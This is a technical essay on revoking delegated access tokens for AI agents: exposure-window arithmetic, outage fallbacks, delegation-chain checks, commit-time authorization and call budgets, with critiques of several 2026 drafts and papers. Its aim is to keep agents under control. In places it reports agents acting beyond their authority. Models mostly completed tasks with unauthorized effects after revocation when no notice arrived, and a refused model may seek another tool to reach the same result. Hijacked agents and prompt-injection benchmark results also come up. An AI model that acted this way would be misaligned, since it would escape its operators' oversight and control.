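The gateway can use introspection normally and, when a query gets no answer, fall back to a revocation list that is still within its freshness limit. An attacker who blocks both the queries and the lists can then keep using a revoked token for at most *p + A + e*, the bound for a list alone, instead of for the rest of the token's life. The gateway must measure the list's age after the query times out, because otherwise the waiting time adds to that bound.

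With Legant's polling interval and a 30-second freshness limit, the list covers only the first 15 to 30 seconds of an outage, which is enough for a server restart. A longer outage needs a separate source of new lists. The gateway can carry on if the issuer can still sign lists and a content delivery network can deliver them while the introspection endpoint is down, but not if the same database failure stops both signing and introspection.

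A gateway shouldn't let a failed fetch replace a list that is still fresh. Apache's web server, which can fetch OCSP answers for its visitors, has had a bug that made it discard a good saved answer after a temporary failure and send the error instead. The gateway should also save inactive answers. Suppose the server reports the purchasing agent's token as inactive and then goes down. If the gateway falls back to a list that predates the revocation, it could accept a token that it refused half a second earlier. To prevent this, the gateway can keep the inactive answer until it has a list signed after that answer.

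Singla's draft doesn't allow a list to replace the live query in Tiers 2 and 3. If a verifier subscribes to the draft's optional push notices and three deliveries in a row fail, the registry marks the subscription as degraded, and the verifier must use the list or live queries until delivery recovers.

Another compromise is to refuse only consequential actions. During an outage, the gateway could permit catalogue searches and refuse orders. This doesn't lengthen the exposure window for orders, but a revoked agent could keep searching until the server recovered or its token expired. The gateway may also have to refuse some searches, such as those that send the agent's text to an outside supplier, because they could leak confidential plans.

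The gateway can also stop sending queries for a while after repeated failures, which is called a circuit breaker. After five failures in a row, for example, it might treat every status as unknown for ten seconds and then send a single test query. Calls no longer wait for a server that is probably down, and the server has time to recover. The pause doesn't lengthen the exposure window if the gateway refuses calls of unknown status. If it uses a list, the list's own bound still applies. If it fails open, a revoked token can work for up to ten seconds after the server recovers. The gateway should count only failures that affect the whole server, because otherwise one agent that exceeds its query limit could stop the checks for all the others.

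In the table's scenario, the gateway loses contact with the authorization server for ten minutes, and the company revokes the purchasing agent's token just after the outage begins. The agent keeps making two calls a second. The figures exclude clock error and waiting time.

| Rule when the status is unknown | Longest exposure | Calls possible after revocation | Effect on honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
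| Refuse every call | None | None | All work stops for ten minutes |
| Use a list up to 30 seconds old, then refuse | 30 seconds | 60 | All work stops after 15 to 30 seconds |
| Refuse orders, permit searches | None for orders, 600 seconds for searches | About 1,190 searches | Orders stop for ten minutes |
| Permit every call | 600 seconds | 1,200, including about 12 orders | None |
| Permit every call, and pause queries for ten seconds at a time | Up to 610 seconds | Up to 1,220 | None |

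For the purchasing agent, it works best if the gateway checks all calls against the list while the list is fresh, and refuses orders but permits searches once it is stale. A revoked agent could then place orders for at most 30 seconds, and honest agents could search throughout the outage.

### Retries

Agents can make an outage worse because their software usually repeats a failed call, and the language model may try again after the software gives up. Retries at different levels multiply. If the model attempts an order three times, its tool library makes three attempts each time, and the gateway sends three queries for each of those, a single order produces 27 queries. At 200 intended calls a second, the authorization server would receive 5,400 queries a second. That load may keep the server down even if it could have recovered under normal traffic.

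Only one level should therefore retry, and it should wait longer after each failure. Singla requires this of clients that receive a 429. The recommended delay starts at one second and doubles up to an hour, plus up to a second of random delay, and the client must not retry before the time the server has set. Version 0.3 of the protocol introduced the doubling in place of a delay that grew linearly, to dampen surges of lookups during long failures.

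The random part of the delay is small, so if 10,000 agents fail at the same moment and follow the formula, they all return within about a second of one another, even after a 16-second wait. A random delay as long as the wait itself would spread them out better. The draft also requires a client that still receives a 429 after five such attempts to stop retrying for at least an hour. On a strict reading, this could force a gateway that exceeded its limit to refuse Tier 2 calls for that hour.

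A gateway with a half-second deadline can't wait one second before retrying. It can quickly try one other replica and should leave later retries to the agent's software. The refusal should carry an error code that the software can act on without involving the model, because a model that receives only "access denied" may look for another tool that achieves the same result.

### An order during an outage

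Suppose the company's gateway allows 500 milliseconds for introspection and accepts a list up to 30 seconds old. It last received a list signed at 10:00:00, and it lost contact with the authorization server a few seconds later. At 10:00:20 the company revokes the purchasing agent's token. The agent then tries to place a $400 order:

1. At 10:00:33.5 the gateway finishes its offline checks, starts the 500-millisecond deadline and queries the server.
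2. After 200 milliseconds it has no connection, so it tries a second replica with the 300 milliseconds that remain.
3. At 10:00:34 the deadline passes. The gateway abandons the query and treats the status as unknown.
4. It looks for the token in its list and doesn't find it. The list is 34 seconds old, so the token's absence proves nothing.
5. The gateway refuses the order with a 503. The error states that the token's status is unavailable, that the gateway has not sent the order, and that the agent may retry after ten seconds.
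6. The agent's software waits ten seconds plus a random delay and tries again at 10:00:47. The server is back and replies `"active": false` within 20 milliseconds. The gateway refuses the order with a 403, and the software stops retrying.

With a 60-second freshness limit, the gateway would have accepted the list at step 4 and sent the order to the supplier 14 seconds after the company revoked the token. If the company hadn't revoked the token, the 30-second limit would have delayed a valid order by about 13 seconds.

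## Revoking delegated tokens and work already under way

The purchasing agent may hand parts of its task to other agents. Suppose it uses its own token to derive a second for a sourcing agent, which derives a third for a negotiating agent, which derives a fourth for an ordering agent. To place an order, the ordering agent presents the fourth token to the gateway, together with the three above it. The company then finds that an attacker has hijacked the sourcing agent, and revokes the second token. The fourth token is unexpired and correctly signed, and it isn't on the revocation list. If the gateway looks up only the fourth token, it permits the order.

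Revoking the lower tokens as well doesn't solve this, because agents can derive tokens offline and the authorization server may have no record of them. Even with a complete record, the hijacked agent could sign a new token with a new identifier a second later. The gateway therefore has to check the whole chain.

### Four tokens in each mode

Suppose the four tokens expire at 10:15, 10:12, 10:08 and 10:03, and the company revokes the second at 10:02.

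With a signed list, the gateway makes four local lookups and finds that the second token is revoked. The exposure window is the same as for a single token, *p + A + e*. If the tokens' statuses come from different lists, each list needs its own freshness limit.

A standard introspection query carries one token, so checking all four tokens takes four queries per call, or 7,200 for 1,800 calls. The gateway can send each call's queries at the same time to limit the delay. For tokens derived offline, the gateway needs a server that can check the whole chain, which takes one query. Checking only the root token wouldn't reveal that the company had revoked the second token.

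In expiry-only mode, the gateway waits for tokens to expire. Each child token expires no later than its parent, so the fourth token stops working at 10:03. The hijacked sourcing agent can still derive replacements until its own token expires at 10:12, which is enough time for 1,200 calls at two a second.

| Mode | Checks for each call | Longest exposure, apart from clock error and waiting time |
|---|---|---|
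| Signed list, 30-second freshness limit | Four local lookups | 30 seconds |
| Introspection without caching | One query for the whole chain, or four separate queries | None |
| Expiry only | No status check | 600 seconds |

### Asor's check of the whole chain

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, sets out eight checks that a gateway can make offline. It refuses the call at the first failure:

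1. Every token has a valid signature, and the root's signature matches a key the gateway trusts.
2. Each child contains the hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a broader token.
3. The depth counters start at zero, rise by one and stay within the root's maximum.
4. No child has broader permissions or looser limits than its parent.
5. Every token is within its validity period, and no child expires after its parent.
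6. The agent proves that it holds the key named in the last token.
7. If a token refers to a Token Status List, the gateway looks it up in a cached copy. It refuses the call if the issuer has revoked any token in the chain.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

The seventh check would catch the sourcing agent's token, but only if that token has a status reference, which Asor makes optional. An agent that derives a token offline would need a list position reserved for it in advance. If only the root has a reference, the company can stop the whole chain but not the sourcing agent's branch alone. A hijacked agent gains nothing by leaving references out of the tokens it derives, because the gateway still looks up the agent's own token.

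Asor lets local policy determine whether revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. The choice makes little difference to a gateway that runs all eight checks, because each derived token's chain includes the revoked token. It matters more if a service caches its approval of the fourth token and later accepts that token without its parents.

The seventh check also doesn't set a maximum age for the cached list, so the operator has to choose one and document the resulting delay for each deployment. For immediate revocation of a whole subtree, Asor points to Sweeney's Delegation Server, which takes part in every call.

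### Cascades at the issuer

The issuer can instead trace the delegation chain when it revokes a token. In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), the issuer creates every delegated token and records its ancestors' identifiers. If the company revokes token B in the chain A, B, C, D, the issuer searches its records for every token descended from B. It then marks B, C and D as revoked, preferably in one database transaction. The verifier has to look up only the token it receives.

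This is efficient if tokens are used far more often than they are revoked. The issuer must check the parent's signature, algorithm and expiry before creating a child token, but the listed checks don't include revocation. An attacker with B could therefore request a child token, E, after the cascade has finished. The verifier would accept E because it looks up only E, not its ancestor B.

ACAP requires a revocation check on the parent token when a person has approved the delegation. The issuer should make the same check for every delegation, and should prevent a delegation from completing while a revocation cascade is in progress. Alternatively, verifiers could look up every identifier in the token's ancestry, as in Asor's design.

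Yakung also claims that if a child's expiry is capped at its parent's, revoking the parent effectively expires all its descendants, even without a lookup. The cap can't do this, because revocation doesn't change the expiry time in any token. In the draft's example, the child has 23 hours and 55 minutes left when the issuer creates it, and a verifier that skipped the lookup could accept it for all of that time. The draft itself was set to expire on 27 September 2026.

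*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), a proposal from China Mobile, defines a revocation request that names an agent instead of a token. This helps an operator who knows which agent has gone wrong but not which tokens it holds. The request also includes a reason and a cascade depth. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 also revokes all agents below it. The request can instead suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions. In the sample response, one request revokes the named agent, three agents below it and 15 tokens.

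Limiting a revocation's depth could conflict with Asor's checks. If the company revokes only the sourcing agent and its tokens, a gateway that checks every ancestor will also refuse the negotiating and ordering agents. The two systems would need the same rule for whether the lower agents may continue, and might need to give them new tokens from another parent. The "completed" status in the sample response doesn't mean that any gateway has enforced the revocation. The security considerations section still reads "TBD".

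### An agent with two parents

Suppose the purchasing agent and a maintenance agent both delegate work to the same freight agent, and the company revokes the purchasing agent's grant to the freight agent. If the revocation cascades to everything below that grant, the freight agent also stops working for the maintenance agent, whose grant is still valid.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each grant as a link, or edge, in a graph that starts from trusted roots. Let *G* be the graph, *e* the withdrawn grant, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a root can reach through valid grants. The agents that should lose authority are:

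T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had no path to a root except through the withdrawn grant. The freight agent isn't among them because it still has a path through the maintenance agent. This rule assumes that one valid path is enough. If the company required approval from both parents, withdrawing either grant should stop the freight agent.

The calculation has to be separate for each permission. If the purchasing agent's grant allowed orders and the maintenance agent's allowed only searches, the freight agent should still be able to search but not order. Separate tokens make this fairly simple, because the gateway can refuse the chain through the purchasing agent and accept the one through the maintenance agent. A request that revokes all of a named agent's tokens is more likely to revoke too much. Chen and Su give no rule for shared agents.

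When a company withdraws several grants at once, it needs to calculate their effects together. If it withdraws both of the freight agent's grants but calculates each withdrawal separately, each calculation still counts the other grant as valid, so combining the results would leave the agent authorized with no valid path. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs and found that, in an average of 21.25% of the sampled combinations, it missed at least one agent that should have lost authorization.

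VERA gives the verifier signed evidence so that it doesn't have to query a central service. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence includes a path with no revoked grants. For each agent that loses authority, it includes a signed list of all the grants that agent had accepted, so nobody can hide a grant that is still valid.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, running each 20 times. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several parents. In 320 withdrawals selected because they left a shared agent with another valid grant, VERA always preserved the agent, while a cascade through the subtree always revoked it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the subtree cascade revoked exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. A cascade confined to one organization did so 49.0% of the time, and it missed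 agents in all 880 cases where authority crossed into another organization.

VERA's perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its own definition, because that definition also determined which answers counted as correct. The repeated runs add little independent evidence, and the workflows were controlled examples. The other methods' failures are more informative because they show how much the choice of rule can matter once agents share work.

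Verifying the evidence took about 464 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents. A gateway does this when a revocation arrives, not on every call. VERA doesn't deliver revocations, so it still needs a list or another channel to carry them.

### Between the check and the effect

All of these methods determine when a gateway stops accepting a token, but an action the gateway has already allowed may happen later. Suppose the gateway learns at 10:00:00 that a token is active and forwards an order. The company revokes the token a tenth of a second later, and the supplier records the order at 10:00:03. The gateway followed the rules, but the order took effect after the revocation.

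Let *h* be the longest time between the gateway's acceptance of a call and its effect. After a revocation at time *r*, the last effect can occur as late as:

r + exposure window + h

A fresher list or an uncached query shortens the exposure window but doesn't change *h*, because neither can recall a request that the gateway has already sent. For a queued job, *h* may be several hours.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the same limit for PORTICO, a monitor that gives coding agents temporary access and withdraws it when a subtask ends. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse withdrawn access, while an otherwise identical system without revocation permitted all ten. The test handled requests one at a time. If requests run concurrently, the monitor has to put calls and revocations in a single order or check again immediately before a call takes effect, because otherwise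 revocation stops only calls it has not yet approved.

### A second check with the effect

A second query just before the order shortens the gap, but the company could still revoke the token between that query and the order. The service can close the gap by checking the token and recording the order in one atomic operation, which no other change can interrupt. The order then takes effect only if the token has not already been revoked.

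*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization. The service must find at least one complete, current justification for the exact action. It may use a second valid grant if the first is no longer valid, but it can't combine parts of two invalid ones. For instance, the freight agent couldn't combine a revoked permission to order with a live permission to search.

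The atomic operation is simplest when one database holds both the revocation records and the orders. If different organizations hold them, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived permission that the order service can use only once, for one specific order. The order service uses up the reservation as it records the order. If the approval service can't cancel reservations, an order may still go through after revocation until its reservation expires.

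In one experiment, coding agents prepared software for release, and the experimenter then revoked their permission to publish it to production. A service that checked only whether the software had changed still published all twelve releases, while a service with commit-time authorization, which checks permission at the moment of publishing, published none. In a separate test with the LangChain agent framework, commit-time authorization blocked 28 unauthorized writes that LangChain's normal path applied. A typical decision took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than with a direct authorization check.

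The same study suggests that companies shouldn't rely on agents to detect revocations. All five models had the authorization rule, but without a notice they mostly completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all such effects for three models and fewer for the other two.

The company can make an atomic check in its own order service, but the supplier's system is outside that transaction. Unless the supplier also checks a reservation, an order could leave the company just before revocation and reach the supplier just after. The company would then have to ask the supplier to cancel it.

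### Stopping queued jobs

At 09:59 a purchasing agent schedules an order for 18:00, and at 10:00 the company revokes the agent's token. The program that runs the queue may use its own credentials and never check the agent's token. Cancelling the agent's task or shutting the agent down doesn't necessarily remove the order from the queue.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for withdrawing a root grant and accounting for all the work that depends on it:

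1. The issuer retires the grant in one durable step, which they call a cut. Nobody can obtain new authority under it afterwards.
2. Each service that carries out actions adds a "fence", a point in its own log after which it rejects any request that relies on the retired grant.
3. The service accounts for pending jobs and for requests it accepted before the fence.
4. A coordinator matches every message between services with an acceptance, a rejection or an enforced expiry. Without this step, a job in transit could be missing from both services' records.
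5. A verifier reports that the grant can cause no further protected actions, that some work remains open, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success.

An agent can continue work that another valid grant also covers, but it must explicitly switch to that grant and perform the same operation with no wider effects. The freight agent could finish the maintenance agent's job this way without keeping the purchasing agent's authority.

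Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases. In two, the worker acknowledged a cancellation, but the service still accepted the worker's scheduled action. In a third case, with a cut but no fence, the service also accepted the action. When the service also had a fence, it rejected the late action in both cases. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a process held outdated records. A separate checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records.

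These tests support the distinction between stopping new grants and blocking actions already scheduled. But they ran locally on inert records, without real suppliers or cloud services, so they don't show how quickly a company could install fences across a large system. The proof also holds only if every delegation passes through the issuer, so it doesn't cover tokens that agents derive offline. A fence could still reject such a token if the service found the retired root in its chain, but the issuer couldn't account for every copy. If one service can't report its pending work or install a fence, the result stays indeterminate.

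The queue has to store the grant that authorized each job. Checking the original 15-minute token at 18:00 would reject legitimate jobs too, because that token expired hours earlier. The queue could instead request a new token from the issuer when the job is due, as an agent does after waiting overnight for approval. This also works in expiry-only mode.

### When a revocation is complete

A company also needs to know when it can safely report that a revocation has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

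| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every assigned gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No prohibited action has taken effect during a fixed observation period |

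Evidence from the first four stages can't show that revocation is complete. Suppose two systems have identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway blocks the agent. In the other, the receiver can't reach one gateway, which permits another call. Someone with only those records can't tell which system blocked the agent at every gateway.

Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations from Keycloak, an open-source identity server, to four gateways. Both receivers stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked one of them from contacting its gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls still changed a file or database. No calls succeeded when delivery worked normally or after the researchers removed the block. A second, separately built deployment gave the same results.

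The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in real systems. But it shows that access can continue even when delivery is reported as successful.

The researchers also revoked an agent's access after its first tool call in each of a series of tasks. Working gateways denied all 31 calls the agent made after that. When the receivers stored the revocation but the gateways didn't enforce it, all 344 later calls went through and 145 changes took effect. The test used one model and ten tasks, and the agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs. The results are therefore better evidence of whether gateways stop calls than of how much harm a capable agent would do.

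Across eight fault scenarios, a rule that treated C3 as completion was wrong in seven, and one that relied on gateway receipts was wrong in five. The full rule made no errors, but the researchers had designed the scenarios themselves. Even C5 covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator specified, so an observation period that ended at noon would miss a job due at 18:00.

A signed list with an enforced freshness limit reduces the need for receipts, because no gateway can accept the revoked token once *p + A + e* has passed. Liu and colleagues allow for this kind of exception, since their proof doesn't apply if gateways can be relied on to fail closed. The company would still have to account for calls and jobs that the gateways accepted earlier.

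## When a revocation check may be skipped

A gateway that skips the revocation check accepts a token until it expires. To decide whether that is safe, the company needs to know how much the agent could do in the meantime:

calls after revocation ≤ call rate × exposure window

The purchasing agent makes two calls a second, and the company revokes its token with 840 seconds left. If the gateway relies on expiry alone, the agent can make up to 1,680 more calls. With a signed list that has a 60-second freshness limit and a five-second publication delay, the token can keep working for up to 65 seconds, enough for about 130 calls. If the gateway instead uses introspection and caches the answers for ten seconds, the agent can make about 20 calls.

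An attacker who controls the agent has good reason to make it call faster. At 100 calls a second, the same three arrangements allow 84,000, 6,500 and 1,000 calls. The call rate in the formula should therefore be the highest rate the gateway accepts. If the gateway limits each agent to five calls a second, the agent can make at most 4,200 calls in 840 seconds.

*A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) describes a similar measure by Michał Piszczek that also includes harm. The measure multiplies the time needed to complete a revocation by the rate of accepted actions and their average irreversible impact. If a company can't quantify the impact, Piszczek suggests reporting the number of actions at risk.

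The average can understate the harm, because an attacker will choose the most harmful actions. At the purchasing agent's usual rate of orders, 130 calls would cost about $650, but an attacker who orders with every call could spend $65,000.

### Time limits and call limits

A token can also limit the number of calls. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that time limits let harm grow with an agent's speed, while call limits don't. Parakhin compares a token to a processor's cached copy of a value in memory. The copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original, as a token does when it is revoked. Some processors discard a copy after a set time, and others refresh it at set points in the program.

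For tokens, the second method is to grant the agent *n* operations, after which it must ask the issuer for a new credential. If the company revokes the agent's permission when the agent has used *k* operations, the agent can perform at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works, before the issuer refuses to renew.

Parakhin tested four methods in a simulation: expiry alone, a periodic check with the issuer, a revocation notice sent to every agent, and a call limit. The simulation measures time in ticks, which have no fixed length. Each method ran ten times in each of three scenarios. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations.

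| Scenario | Expiry alone | Periodic check | Notice | Call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sales agent, 100 operations a tick | 6,000 | 2,400 | 500 | 50 |
| Ten banking agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in a tick | 29.9 | 35.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 |
| Five agents, with a burst of 12 operations a tick that triggers revocation | 2,950.8 | 10.8 | 108.0 | 16.0 |

Parakhin presents as the central result that the call limit cut unauthorized operations by a factor of 120 in the sales scenario. This factor follows directly from the settings. The time-limited credential lasted 60 ticks, while the call-limited one allowed 50 operations, which the agent used up in half a tick. A time-limited credential that lasted half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations. A drawback of the call limit is that an honest agent working at that speed would need 120 renewals in 60 ticks.

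The call limit did slightly worse than expiry alone in the banking scenario because the time-limited credentials had only 20 ticks left at revocation and the agents were slow to use up their 60 operations. In the third scenario, the call limit allowed 184 times fewer unauthorized operations than expiry. The time-limited credential lasted 3,000 ticks and could not expire before the simulation stopped at 300, so a longer simulation would have made the difference even larger. The periodic check did better than both.

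These results mostly confirm the arithmetic, but the arithmetic does support call limits for agents whose speed may change. At two calls a second, a 50-call limit is equivalent to a 25-second lifetime. If an attacker raises the rate to 100 calls a second, the 25-second token allows 2,500 calls and the 50-call token still allows 50. For slow agents the advantage reverses. An agent that makes one call an hour would take two days to use up 50 calls, so a token with a call limit also needs an expiry time. With both limits:

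calls after revocation ≤ min(call rate × exposure window, calls left)

A lower limit means more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal with a limit of 50 operations, and 10% with a limit of ten. Parakhin recommends against credentials limited only by time for agents that perform more than about ten operations a second. The purchasing agent normally stays below that rate, but an attacker could push it above that rate unless the gateway enforces a rate limit.

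In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South makes the same case for call limits. South considers expiry times poorly suited to fast agents and revocation along delegation chains largely unsolved. A strict limit on operations would keep the possible impact predictable even if revocation came late. In one of South's examples, an agent reallocating an advertising budget may make hundreds of calls in seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. A call limit would restrict the number of transfers, but the company would also need to limit their size, since a single transfer could move the whole budget.

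### Call budgets in AgentCap

*AgentCap* puts a call budget into every signed token. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine runs checks that include the agent's trust score and whether sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source. If the call passes, the engine issues a token, and a gateway checks the remaining budget before it forwards the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

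After revocation, an agent with a one-call token could make at most one payment. But the policy engine has to approve every payment in advance, so this design still depends on an online service. If the purchasing agent used one-call tokens for its orders, it would need about 18 in 15 minutes. The gateway could instead make the same number of live introspection queries and leave no exposure apart from the waiting time.

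A budget also applies equally to good and bad calls. In a controlled prompt-injection test, *AgentCap* blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended task. A comparison system with only lifetimes and budgets admitted eight calls before its budget ran out.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the full system reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Each result comes from a single run. The results reflect all the checks together, so they don't measure what budgets contribute. *AgentCap* also doesn't treat a budget as a reason to drop its revocation check.

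Delegation can multiply a token's budget. *AgentCap* requires a child token's budget to be no larger than its parent's, but doesn't state a limit on the children's combined budget. Under that rule alone, an agent with a ten-call token could give ten calls to each of five other agents. To keep the total at ten, the gateway would have to charge every child's calls to the parent's budget.

### Who keeps the count

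In Parakhin's simulation, the agent tracks its own remaining operations and asks for renewal when none are left. A hijacked agent could ignore that count, so the gateway has to do the counting.

Enforcing a call limit is simple with one gateway. If four gateways each keep their own count, an agent with a 50-call token can make 50 calls through each, or 200 in total. That total doesn't depend on the agent's speed, so the company may be able to accept it. The company could also give each gateway a quarter of the limit, but then an honest agent whose calls all went through one gateway would run out after about 12 calls.

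To enforce a limit of exactly 50 calls, the gateways need a shared counter that they check and reduce in one atomic operation. Otherwise, two gateways could each find one call left and permit it. The counter is itself an online dependency. If it doesn't respond, the gateway can't tell how many calls are left and must fail open or closed, as with a revocation check. This objection is an inference from how budgets work, and neither Parakhin nor *AgentCap* measured the overhead of a shared counter.

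The counter can at least be kept in the same data centre as the gateways, so they don't have to contact the issuer on every call. Many deployments may already have a suitable database. For example, Singla's AIP draft requires production verifiers that run on several servers to keep their cache of validated tokens in a shared store.

A shared counter also weakens the case for skipping revocation checks, because the company could revoke a token by setting its counter to zero. Every gateway would then refuse the next call. A company that already has such a counter can revoke tokens almost immediately with little extra overhead.

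### Seven conditions for skipping

*NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (Housley, 2024; RFC 9608) defines a mark that issuers put in an X.509 certificate when they won't publish revocation information for it. Verifiers needn't check a marked certificate for revocation. The standard covers certificates rather than agent tokens, but two of its rules apply well to tokens too. The other five conditions in the table are inferences from how agent tokens work.

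| Condition | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Very short lifetime | The token may expire before a revocation could take effect | Housley, for certificates |
| Low cap on calls or value | The possible loss has a ceiling | Inferred. South and *AgentCap* support call limits, but not as grounds for skipping |
| Read-only or reversible actions | The company can tolerate or undo a bad call | Inferred. Singla relaxes the check for low-risk permissions but still requires one |
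| Key-bound token | A thief can't use a copied token without the key | Inferred |
| One audience | One verifier receives every call and can count them | Inferred |
| No further delegation | The agent can't pass its authority to others | Housley, who bars the mark from certificates that can issue others |
| Renewal that the issuer can refuse | A revoked agent's authority ends with its current token | Inferred |

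Each condition can fail in a way that is easy to overlook.

**Very short lifetime.** Housley considers it pointless to revoke a certificate that expires before anyone could detect a problem, report it and distribute the revocation. By that reasoning, how short a lifetime must be depends on how fast the company can react. If monitoring detects a hijacked agent in one second and a signed list reaches the gateway 15 seconds later, a 60-second token isn't short enough, because revocation could still prevent up to 44 seconds of misuse, or 88 calls by the purchasing agent.

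The condition should apply to the token's total lifetime rather than its remaining lifetime. Suppose a gateway skips the check for any token with less than 20 seconds left. If the company revokes the purchasing agent's token with 840 seconds left, the gateway refuses the agent's calls for 820 seconds. The gateway then stops checking, and the agent can make another 40 calls before the token expires. A gateway that uses remaining lifetime must at least keep refusing tokens it already knows are revoked.

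A low cap justifies skipping the revocation check only if it covers everything the agent can do, and a limit on one token may not. The purchasing agent's token caps each order at $500 but sets no total. An agent with 20 tokens, each limited to ten calls, can make 200 calls. Parakhin's bound has the same limitation because it applies separately to each permission.

An action is reversible only if the company notices the problem in time. If a supplier accepts cancellations for an hour and the company finds the bad order after two hours, the order is effectively permanent. Reversing many small actions can also be expensive, even if each is easy to undo. Read-only access carries a different risk, which is that information may be disclosed.

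Binding a token to a key makes some token thefts harmless, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, which still passes the proof-of-possession check with its own key. Lane reports Piszczek's related point that hostile code inside the client can use the legitimate software to sign without stealing the key.

The one-audience condition holds only if the name in the token's audience field refers to one gateway, or to several that share a counter. The field may name a group of services. If the name is "company tools" and four gateways accept it, the agent can use the token in four places and may have a separate budget at each.

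A gateway that skips the revocation check should allow no further delegation, which means refusing both derived tokens and permissions to create agents. Otherwise, a token with a 60-second lifetime and a ten-call budget might let its holder create a hundred child tokens, each with its own ten calls. Singla's list of threats includes a similar case, in which an agent with permission to create other agents does so before its token expires.

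A short token lifetime can replace a revocation check if the issuer can refuse renewal. Singla's draft limits Tier 1 tokens to an hour and Tier 2 and 3 tokens to five minutes, but agents sign their own tokens. Without a revocation check, a revoked agent could keep replacing a five-minute token for as long as the delegation behind it is valid, perhaps for days. The relevant lifetime is therefore that of the delegation, which the agent can't renew by itself.

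A cautious company would skip the check only when all seven conditions hold, though it could relax one if another makes up for it. For instance, a token might authorize a single irreversible payment of ten cents. If the company accepts that token after revocation, it loses at most ten cents, however fast the agent acts, provided the agent can't obtain more such tokens.

### Read-only access and confidential data

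Permission to read a file can do harm even though reading leaves the file unchanged, because the company can't make an agent forget confidential contracts it has read. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records and still has their contents after revocation. The purchasing agent could read 120 contracts in 60 seconds, and a later revocation would protect only those it hadn't yet opened.

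The gateway may skip the revocation check on reads if everything the token can open could become public without harm, as with a supplier's published price list. Customer records, source code and unpublished prices don't meet this test, even if the token allows no changes, so the gateway should check revocation before every read of them, or at least before the first read of each sensitive file.

The agent's other permissions also matter, because it can do more damage with a confidential file if it can also send email. *AgentCap* lets a company prohibit such combinations, and its analysis tool looks for them before deployment. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the tool examined all 28 pairs and found that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. These checks reduce the risk of reading, but they can't cover every path. Some attacks that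 still succeeded against *AgentCap* aimed only to influence the agent's written answer, which doesn't pass through the tool gateway.

A search can also disclose information in the query. If the agent searches a supplier's catalogue for 10,000 replacement parts for a product that the company hasn't announced, the supplier learns about the product, even if the search results are public. A catalogue search therefore counts as harmless only if the company could also tolerate revealing the search terms, or if the search runs on the company's own copy of the catalogue.

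A web request's method isn't a reliable guide either, because a request that retrieves a page may also start a job or incur a charge. Singla's draft lists web downloads among its "non-destructive but high-risk" permissions and requires proof of possession for them. It places web-form submission in Tier 2 because a form can create an account or have financial effects. Companies should likewise classify permissions by their possible consequences, including disclosure.

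### Who decides

The issuer, the verifier and the permission itself could each determine whether a check is necessary.

In Housley's standard, the issuer decides when a revocation check may be skipped. A certificate authority must mark every certificate for which it won't publish revocation information. The mark is inside the signed certificate, so the holder can't add it later. A verifier that supports the standard skips the revocation check when it finds the mark. If a marked certificate also points to a revocation list or an OCSP server, the verifier must reject it.

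A company could add the same kind of mark to its agents' tokens. The gateway should honour the mark only in tokens signed by the issuer. Otherwise, an agent could derive a token and exempt it from revocation checks.

The issuer may also use the mark by mistake. If a certificate authority put it in a one-year certificate, verifiers would accept that certificate all year, even if somebody stole its key. Housley's only remedy is to revoke the certificate authority. For agent tokens, every gateway would likewise have to stop trusting the issuer's key, which would also disable all the honest agents. A gateway can reduce this risk by refusing marked tokens with a lifetime above its own limit, such as 60 seconds.

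Housley also permits the mark in some certificates that never expire, such as one that records a device's model and serial number at the factory, because those facts don't change. This exception doesn't suit capability tokens, since an agent's permissions can change at any time.

The verifier knows more than the issuer about what each action does. A supplier, for example, may know that an order becomes final after ten minutes, or that a search reveals customer-specific prices. If the supplier bears the loss from a bad order, it also has good reason to set the rule for skipping checks. But it may not know how quickly the issuer detects compromise, whether the agent can renew its own tokens, or what other tokens the agent holds. An operator under pressure to reduce delays may also be tempted to classify too many actions as harmless.

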